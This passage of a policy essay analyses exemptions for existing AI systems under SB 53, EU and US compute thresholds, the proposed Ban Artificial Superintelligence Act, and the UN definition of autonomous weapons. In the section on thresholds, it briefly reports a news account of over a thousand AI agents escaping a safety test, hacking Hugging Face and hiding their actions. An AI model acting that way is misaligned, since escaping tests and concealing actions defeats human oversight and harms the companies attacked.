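The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law took effect in January 2026, and a frontier model that was already available then seems to need no report unless its developer substantially modifies it. The exemption is narrower than Early's, because the law's duties to report serious incidents and to maintain a safety framework make no exception for older models.

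SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they determine when a model is modified enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide this.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy SB 53, does not define the phrase either. The closest passage covers updates to reports on models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. It also reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if a model is "similarly safe or safer". This is a workable test of when a risk assessment is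 out of date, but a Californian official could not use it to determine which new versions of a model OpenAI regards as substantially modified.

Criteria that companies write for themselves can leave compliance open to dispute. In early 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). The disagreement was over ambiguous wording in that framework. If companies also write the criteria for what counts as a modification, they have little reason to make them precise.

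Under SB 53, the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification counts toward a model's total, along with the compute from the original training run. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. Splitting the extra training into ten smaller runs would not change the total.

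### Four changes to one hiring program

Suppose Early's program uses another company's frontier model to read applications. Early makes a series of changes after the cut-off date, and finally one of its customers changes how the program is used. The conclusions about the EU exemption are predictions, since no court or authority has yet ruled on a case like this.

| Change | Early's EU exemption | One-third guide | SB 53 report |
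|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that misreads employment dates | Continues | Not exceeded | Not required |
| Retrain the ranking every month | Probably continues at first, but less certain as changes add up | Not exceeded | Not required |
| Switch to a newer language model | Probably ends | Not exceeded, since Early trains nothing | Required from the new model's developer |
| Rank existing staff for promotion | Probably ends for that customer | Not exceeded | Not required |

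The bug fix is the easy case because it makes the program do what Early designed it to do, and the Blue Guide would treat it as maintenance. The fix may still change which applicants reach the shortlist, so a change in results alone can't be enough to end an exemption.

Monthly retraining is harder because each step is small. Suppose the program shortlists 20 percent of applicants over fifty in December 2027, and each retraining lowers that rate by 0.3 percentage points. Nobody would call one such step a redesign. After 24 months, however, the rate is 12.8 percent, 36 percent lower than at the start. *Update Opacity* (2026) includes material changes to a system's data among the changes that can lead to a reassessment. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would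 add to companies' costs. Such a check would work for Early only if someone had kept the December 2027 version, or at least its test results.

Switching the language model changes how the program processes every application. Hogan Lovells describes significant changes as unplanned ones that affect a system's logic, choice of algorithm or key design decisions, and a new model fits that description well. CERRE is more cautious about covered systems, since a provider may have anticipated the upgrade in its conformity assessment, but Early has no such assessment. Early may also have little choice about switching, because companies that offer language models over the internet regularly retire old versions, and a program that depends on one must then switch or stop working. These retirements could end more exemptions than any regulator does, except where a provider runs its own copy of the model.

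In the last row, a retailer uses the program to rank its own employees for promotion. CERRE considers a very similar case, in which the employer also adds attendance records and video analysis, and concludes that the changes are probably substantial. If the retailer runs the program on its staff without changing it, the better view is that the exemption still ends. Recital 177 links Article 111 to a definition that includes changes of purpose, and otherwise companies could use an exempt hiring program in any other sensitive field without losing the exemption. Early could argue that the exemption survives, because Article 111 mentions only changes in design. If the exemption ends, the retailer would become the provider of the modified system, with all the duties that Early has avoided. Early's other customers would presumably keep the exemption, since their copies haven't changed.

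It is less clear whether a smaller expansion would end the exemption. If the retailer once used the program only for entry-level shop jobs and now uses it for every vacancy, the program is still a hiring tool but affects many more people. CERRE asks the AI Office for guidance on such cases.

Companies can also choose the kind of change that is easiest to defend. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some users of high-risk systems will steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can argue that they have not substantially modified it, even where the effect is the same. This argument should fail under Article 3(23), which depends on how a change affects compliance and purpose, but it works under the one-third guide because writing a prompt uses no training compute.

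### The incentive to leave a program alone

A modification trigger can discourage a company from making its product safer. Suppose Early discovers that its program undervalues applicants who have taken parental leave. Correcting this would cost €50,000 and bring in €80,000 from customers who care about the problem. But the correction requires a new scoring method, and if that ends the exemption, Early will also have to spend €300,000 on complying with the Act. It would then lose €270,000 overall, so it leaves the bias in place. Late, which already complies, might pay only €10,000 to reassess the affected parts. It would still gain €20,000, so it makes the correction.

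These figures are invented, and no study appears to have measured the effect for AI. The same logic applies to the old power plants whose owners risked losing an exemption by upgrading. The incentive probably affects some changes more than others. If customers badly want a better language model, Early may accept the cost of compliance because it would lose business by refusing to switch. It has the least reason to risk its exemption for improvements that mainly benefit rejected applicants, because they are not its customers.

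CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that providers stop improving their systems for fear of new duties. Those companies would benefit from a narrow definition, but the concern is sound. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells see an advantage in the vagueness of "significant changes", because authorities could interpret the phrase broadly and bring more old systems under the Act. A broad definition does shorten the exemption, but it also penalises repairs, and a definition narrow enough to allow them may leave a system exempt for decades.

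Regulators can avoid part of this dilemma by excluding safety improvements from the trigger. The Blue Guide's emphasis on new hazards and higher risks supports this approach. So does the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's law on the security of digital products), under which the test is whether a software update introduces new or increased risks. If the AI Office read "affects compliance" to mean "makes compliance worse", Early could correct its treatment of parental leave and stay exempt. Regulators would lose little by allowing this, because otherwise the threat of losing the exemption would probably stop Early from making the correction.

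Deciding what counts as an improvement is difficult. The provider in Ferrario's hospital meant its fairness constraints and new explanations to help, but clinicians ended up trusting the program less. A new scoring method may treat parents more fairly and older applicants less fairly. Companies would also have a reason to describe every upgrade as a safety measure. An exclusion would be safer if it covered only changes that add no new function or use, and required the company to keep test results from before and after the change. Early would still have some paperwork, but far less than under full compliance.

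A deadline more directly weakens the incentive to avoid repairs. The maker of a benefits program for public authorities has a deadline, so avoiding a repair can only postpone the cost of compliance. Early has no deadline and can avoid that cost for as long as its customers accept the old design.

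## Compute and capability thresholds that leave deployed models out

Early's hiring program is exempt because of the date of its first sale, but the rules on the most powerful general-purpose models mostly don't depend on dates. They apply once a developer has used more than a set number of operations to train a model, so the developer first needs to estimate how many it used.

### Estimating training compute

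For most language models, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, usually short words or parts of longer ones. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

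A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 but less than 40 percent of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with 15 trillion tokens, a developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters.

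A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. If 16,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 65 days, the total is again about 3.6 × 10^25. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models allow either method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. The 400-billion-parameter model would exceed the EU threshold anywhere within that margin, but a model with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations could be on either side.

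Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

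Developers can do this arithmetic in advance and plan to stay below the threshold. A model that uses all of its one trillion parameters for every token reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer that stops at 16.5 trillion uses 9.9 × 10^25 operations and gets a model that is, for practical purposes, just as good.

### Where the American number came from

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they tested and protected them. No model on the market had reached that threshold, so the order exempted every general-purpose model then in use without mentioning any of them. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

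The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for fear that they could help someone design a pathogen. At least one existing model already exceeded it. BioMap, a Chinese company, had trained a 100-billion-parameter protein model on about a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^23 operations. So the drafters do not seem to have had a general policy of setting thresholds above existing models.

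EU negotiators agreed on a training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations less than six weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. GPT-4 was already above that threshold, so the negotiators could not rely on it to exempt existing models and needed the transition period that ends in August 2027.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations in the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The order also covered training in progress, so xAI may have had to report on Grok 3 while building it. But no company is publicly known to have released a model above the threshold while the order was in force.

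The threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the 2023 executive order was revoked. California legislators had already used it in SB 1047, which their governor vetoed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025, explains that the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule of January 2025, used it to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and California adopted the threshold in SB 53 that September. In 2023 the threshold had exempted every general-purpose model in the world, but by the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the same threshold covered some of the leading ones.

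### The thresholds compared

The table compares the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest the result | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 10^26 | More than $100 million in computing costs | Amended before taking effect |
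| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Senate, S. 2938 | 10^26 | None | Not passed |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold.

The provider of a general-purpose model below the EU threshold must still document the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Above the threshold, the provider must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

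Article 51 applies these heavier duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. To rebut the presumption, it may argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model no better than others a tenth of the size would have a strong case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

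A model's age can affect the rebuttal, because "the most advanced models" means something different each year. A model that was among the leaders in 2023 may be far behind them in 2027. Its training compute is still above 10^25 floating-point operations, but its provider can argue more and more convincingly that it no longer has high-impact capabilities. Whether the Commission should accept this argument is debatable, because a model that can help an amateur make a poison can still do so after a better model appears.

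The American state laws have no such procedure. Under them, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs poorly. A program that only predicts protein structures is not a foundation model, so it would fall outside the definition whatever its size.

California's revenue test exempts companies, not models. A frontier developer doesn't have to publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had less than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This spares small businesses, but a company can build a frontier model long before it has much revenue. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay with investors' money. The exemption ends once the company's revenue reaches the threshold, even if the model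 hasn't changed.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. The price of computing falls over time, so the cost condition would have exempted more and more models. At the prices above, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have cost $140 million and been covered. If prices had then fallen 30 percent, the same training run would have cost $98 million and the model would have been exempt.

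New York's original act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the output of another. The March 2026 amendments replaced the act's definitions with ones based on California's, which contain no separate test for distilled models.

S. 2938, a 2025 bill in Congress, would use the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define an "advanced artificial intelligence system." According to a summary by Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

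### Exempt by size

A threshold ignores a model's age, so it treats early and late developers alike. The usual objection that exemptions protect established firms is therefore much weaker here. Developers also have no reason to rush a launch, since releasing a model a year sooner doesn't change its training compute.

A model below the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations stays exempt for as long as anyone runs it, unless further training takes its total compute above the threshold. Deadlines and modification triggers, by contrast, eventually bring some old systems under the rules.

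More new models are likely to cross the thresholds because developers keep building larger ones. In a May 2025 report, Epoch AI extrapolated from past growth to project about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, nearly doubling every year. Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU threshold of 10^25 by about mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, three to nine times as many.

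These counts are probably too low. Epoch AI includes only models that developers have announced, that meet its standard of notability and that involve a new training run above the threshold, so companies' unreleased models are left out. But the projections, made in the first half of 2025, assume that growth continues as before. A chip shortage or a legal pause would lower the projected counts.

The growth in computing capacity suggests that crossing the threshold will become routine. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations. If that cluster held the record, and the record kept doubling at that rate, the largest data centre two years later could do the same work in less than three weeks.

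Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected in 2025 that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 would require 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 operations, so the largest models of 2030 would use at least 10^29. A threshold that legislators had set to cover only the very largest models would by then also cover models that used a thousandth as much compute as the largest.

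A fixed compute threshold covers more companies over time, and whether that is a flaw depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to monitor only the few leading companies, lawmakers would need to raise the threshold or let it move with the largest models. If it is meant to control an ability that is dangerous in absolute terms, such as helping to make a biological weapon, wide coverage is correct, because the ability is no less dangerous when fifty companies can supply it. For that purpose, the threshold covers too few models, because models below it acquire the ability too.

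### When ability no longer follows training compute

Legislators use training compute because it has been a fair guide to what a model can do, and because a developer knows it before training begins. Tests of a model's abilities are more direct, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Compute has become a less reliable guide, however.

Developers need less compute for the same result every year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute required to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, through better designs and training methods. If that rate continues, a developer could use 10^25 operations by about May 2027 to reproduce an ability that first appeared in February 2025 in a model trained with 10^26. The new model would fall below even the EU threshold. The researchers' range for the halving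 time was 5 to 14 months, which puts the date anywhere between mid-2026 and the end of 2028.

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model outperformed the largest Llama 3.1 model on most of the tests it ran, though V3 needed less than a tenth of the training compute. Yet the EU's compute threshold creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities only for Meta's Llama model.

Distillation widens the gap further. Suppose a developer has a covered model and uses it as the teacher for a student with 30 billion parameters. The student trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher wrote. Training the student takes

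6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

The AI Act's preamble says that the total should include compute used to generate synthetic data, so the developer must add the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training text. Producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, since the teacher isn't being trained. If the teacher has 400 billion parameters, generating a trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The student's total is then 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold. Counting the synthetic data is sensible, but here it still leaves the student below the threshold. The student benefits mainly from the compute used to train the teacher, which the total leaves out.

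New York's original distillation clause might not have covered this student model either. At the prices used earlier, 2.6 × 10^24 operations cost about $3.6 million, which is below the clause's $5 million threshold, though the clause would have covered a student twice as large.

In January 2025, DeepSeek measured how much a small model can gain from training on a larger model's solutions. It trained two versions of an existing model with 32 billion parameters. One practised on problems and received a reward for correct answers. The other trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, the first version solved 47 percent of the problems, the second solved 73 percent, and R1 solved 80 percent. The experiment gives little direct evidence about dangerous abilities, since it tested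 mathematics, or about learning from models above the EU threshold, since R1 was probably below it. But it does show that a short round of extra training on a larger model's solutions can teach a small model what it could not easily learn alone.

Users can also get better results from a model after training by using more computation to answer each question. In September 2024, OpenAI released figures for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On one mathematics exam, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, 83 percent with 64 attempts and a vote among the answers, and 93 percent with 1,000 attempts and a separate program to pick the best. Its training compute and legal status were the same in all three cases.

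California and the EU both count the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute each user uses afterwards. Someone who wants 1,000 attempts at every problem has to pay for them, which limits what a person with a small model and a few chips can do. That limit is loosening. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. On those figures, the same amount of hardware supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as it had a year earlier.

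The number of agents matters as well as the quality of each one, but a threshold for training compute applies identically to a single copy of a model and a thousand cooperating copies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated and tried to hide their actions.

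A company can also make an already exempt model more capable without adding to its training compute, for example by connecting a model from 2024 to new tools or running many copies of it together. Under a grandfather clause with a modification trigger, such changes would at least raise the question of whether the system is still the old one, but they don't affect its status under a training compute threshold.

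The growing gap also makes the thresholds harder to check from outside. When developers publish no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. This works as long as ability rises with compute. An unusually efficient model may appear to have crossed the threshold when it has not, and only its developer's records would show the true figure. Image and video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI had to rely on user preferences and how much computing power each developer owned.

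Compute is still useful as a first filter. A model trained with 10^27 operations is far more likely to have new and dangerous abilities than one trained with 10^24, and no other figure is available so early. But the exemption has become riskier since legislators set the threshold, because the best exempt models have improved every year. Most of that improvement has come from models that did not exist at the time.

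### A definition that covers models already in use

Legislators could define dangerous systems by what they can do instead of by a compute threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes this approach. It may cover a large share of the models people use today.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain traits that could lead to it, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

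*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The second is a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks.

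The word "match" broadens the summary's definition considerably, because a system that only equals people at many kinds of task would qualify. People usually understand superintelligence to mean something well beyond human ability. Sanders spoke to Cappelletti of a system "smarter than human beings", and S. 2938 includes superhuman cognitive performance in its definition. The summary also does not specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert. The phrase "easily be modified" extends the definition to models that fall short today but would need only a little more work to qualify.

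The ban on traits reaches further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The first is the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to bypass restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

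The word "possess" matters most for existing systems, because a ban on possession applies to a model that a company trained years ago unless another provision exempts it. A ban on development does not cover finished models, and a rule on deployment may not cover those already released.

Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. His best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so if the sponsors are right, the bill would make today's models illegal.

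Schlangen also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen concedes that people could dispute whether this amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, and "greatly" does not modify that word. He adds that criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer that ignored an obvious risk that its model had a listed trait could be guilty without meaning to break the law.

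The sponsors' public statements support two different answers. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. This suggests he does not want to ban everything people now use. His remarks don't answer Schlangen's objection, though, because the bill's pause and its ban on traits are separate. A model could fall outside the pause on advanced development and still be illegal to possess.

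Other statements suggest that covering current models is part of the purpose. When Casar announced the bill, he said AI models had already become too powerful for anyone to control properly and Congress should ban such systems immediately. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping companies "from building machines humans cannot control". Someone who believes the leading models are already beyond control would hardly want to exempt them because they predate the law. On that view, Schlangen has described the bill's purpose, and the disagreement is about how dangerous the models are.

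That defence works for the leading models but less well for the many weaker ones that the list also seems to cover. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so the capacity to deceive humans, read literally, would include small models that hobbyists run on their laptops. The 30-billion-parameter student model from the earlier example would be illegal to own if it could automate even part of AI research. A court might read the list more narrowly and require a listed trait to be strong enough that it "could lead to" superintelligence, but developers facing prison would not want to depend on that reading.

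The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 had a similar structure. Congress banned some semi-automatic guns by name and others by their features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. It also let owners keep the guns they lawfully had when the law took effect, which removed most of the broad definition's effect on existing weapons. Manufacturers soon sold nearly identical rifles without the listed features. An AI developer could not remove a listed trait so easily, because the trait is the dangerous ability itself, not an attached part. But it could train the model to refuse requests for hacking or weapons design and argue that the model no longer "displays" the trait. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on how hard inspectors have to try to bring the ability out.

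A bill that covers existing models also draws far more opposition than one that exempts them. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI's risks, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti judged in September that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

In an interview released in November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) was an important priority for the next Congress. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the earlier, larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. The drafters will have to decide how much of its research a company may legally assign to AI. If they allow none, they will outlaw the way the leading developers already work. Any higher limit would exempt current practice up to that level, and someone would have to measure AI's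 share of the research inside the companies, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.

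## Whether the UN definition of autonomous weapons covers weapons already in service

A definition based on ability can also cover weapons that armed forces already own. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships against approaching missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the gun searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. The US Navy developed it, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari lists several similar weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target).

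A Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, which is also the one in the Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy. So navies that rely on such guns have a reason to ask for a narrower definition in any treaty.

Some governments have used much narrower definitions. In 2018, China proposed that an autonomous weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. British military doctrine of 2017 used "autonomous" only for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. A Phalanx meets neither definition, since its crew can switch it off and it cannot understand a commander's intent. States could have banned autonomous weapons under either definition without giving up any weapons they owned. It is hard to establish whether either government chose its wording for that reason.

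### Two years of drafts

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) met under the CCW to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" throughout the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024 and May 2025, and two September 2025 rewrites of the first part, which contained the definition. A month later, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements.

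The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The system had to be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Three clauses followed:

- Clause A kept a system within the definition even if a person had set the parameters of its targets.
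- Clause B kept it there even if people could use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment.
- Clause C left the definition open to later changes, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

The December definition covered the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun. Its crew sets parameters, such as how fast an approaching object must fly to count as a threat, but under clause A this did not exclude the gun from the definition. Under clause C, however, states could agree on a broad definition first and exempt ship-defence guns by type afterwards.

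By July 2026, the draft also contained an exclusion based on how people use a weapon. The exclusion, which Italy's delegate read aloud on 31 August, left out a system when the personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" had determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". It could apply to any weapon, old or new, but only in attacks where people had chosen the target, whereas an exclusion by type would exempt a Phalanx in every battle. Italy wanted to leave any exclusion of particular weapon systems to later negotiations.

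Accounts of this debate rely on speech-recognition transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the UN warns are not official records. The warning matters when a dispute is about single words. In the 2026 transcript, for example, Ireland opposes adding "design 2" to the definition, which is almost certainly a mishearing of "designed to".

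The group had not settled the paragraph by 3 September, when the chair asked delegates to leave it alone while he worked on it, according to another United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September.

### Capability instead of purpose

The definition is in paragraph 25 of the report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the definition's opening sentence, which describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and able to do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

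Whether the definition covers older weapons depends mostly on the word "capable". If it had covered only weapons designed to attack people, a navy could have argued that it bought its Phalanx to protect ships. The chair rejected this argument shortly before the group adopted the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said that the definition does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. He did not name the states that made them.

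An owner can describe almost any weapon as defensive, so a test of purpose would have depended heavily on the owner's own account, whereas capability is a fact about the weapon itself. The opening sentence still leaves it unclear whether a drone is already "capable" if it needs its operator's approval for every shot today but could fire without it after one software update.

The phrase about loss of life was a late addition to the opening sentence. On 31 August, the United States asked for the words "with lethal force", and South Korea supported a similar change. Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in international humanitarian law, which limits how states may fight, because that law also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. New Zealand warned that the addition could narrow the definition too far unless states also made clear that "lethal" referred to what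 a weapon could do, not the result of each use.

The chair's statement largely answers New Zealand's concern. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, "including the manner of engagement". Otherwise, the owner of a Phalanx could have argued that the gun falls outside the definition because shooting down a missile with nobody aboard kills nobody. On the chair's reading, the gun qualifies because it can also shoot down an aircraft with a crew. A tank-mounted launcher that can only destroy incoming rockets is a harder case. Its fragments might kill a soldier standing nearby, but the opening sentence does not specify whether such a death counts.

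South Africa proposed that a system should have to "positively identify" its target. It wanted to make identification more certain, but in a definition the word "positively" could have excluded less reliable weapons. A crude older weapon that fires at anything matching a simple signal arguably can't positively identify a target, so the rules might not have covered it. The adopted opening sentence doesn't contain "positively".

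### Old equipment in new networks

A definition based on capability can also cover equipment that nobody has regarded as a weapon. The drafts up to June 2026 required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under those drafts, the station would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data.

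The United States disliked the phrase, and the final text replaced it with "operating together". The chair told delegates that the meaning was the same and that the new words only avoided a term they understood in different ways. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. These parts operate together for a single attack, though nobody built them as one weapon. The next attack may involve different parts, so it may be impossible to list in advance what belongs to the system.

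If Sari is right, a coastal radar from the 1990s could become part of an autonomous weapon when an army connects it to such a network. States that belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Sari suggests they might, on this reading, have to review sensors and software too, and finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

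### The exclusion for targets that people choose

People always make some of the choices in an attack, even with a highly autonomous weapon. Sari points out that operators normally give the weapon a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain shape, and the weapon then finds individual members of that category. If choosing the category counts as selecting the target, no existing weapon selects targets by itself, so a definition that requires this would cover none of them.

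The first sentence of subparagraph A of paragraph 25 keeps a system within the definition when people have only determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence contains the exclusion for a specific target or group of targets. Whether the definition covers a weapon already in service therefore depends on whether its targets count as a category or a "specific group".

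Several delegations wanted to write "group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh argued that a "specific group" might be a broad category from which the system selects targets, whereas in a group of specific targets a person has chosen each one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also preferred that wording. The chair kept his own wording but recorded that a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they give the system a class of targets and it decides which objects to attack, the definition still covers the system.

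States that supported the exclusion argued that it leaves out cases where a person has made the important decision. France reasoned that existing humanitarian law is enough when a human, rather than the system, does the targeting. Italy said the exclusion rightly limited a future agreement to cases where operators do not define the object of the attack. Türkiye called the whole paragraph a negotiated package and would accept refinements only if the exclusion was kept in full. Commenting on another part of the draft, it also worried that the rules might hamper weapons that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications.

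Other states argued more broadly for restraint in regulation. The African group wanted strong rules that would still let states acquire technology for their legitimate defence. Ukraine, which is at war, said an agreement would work only if states were ready to accept it. The same argument from consent helped American car owners win their exemption.

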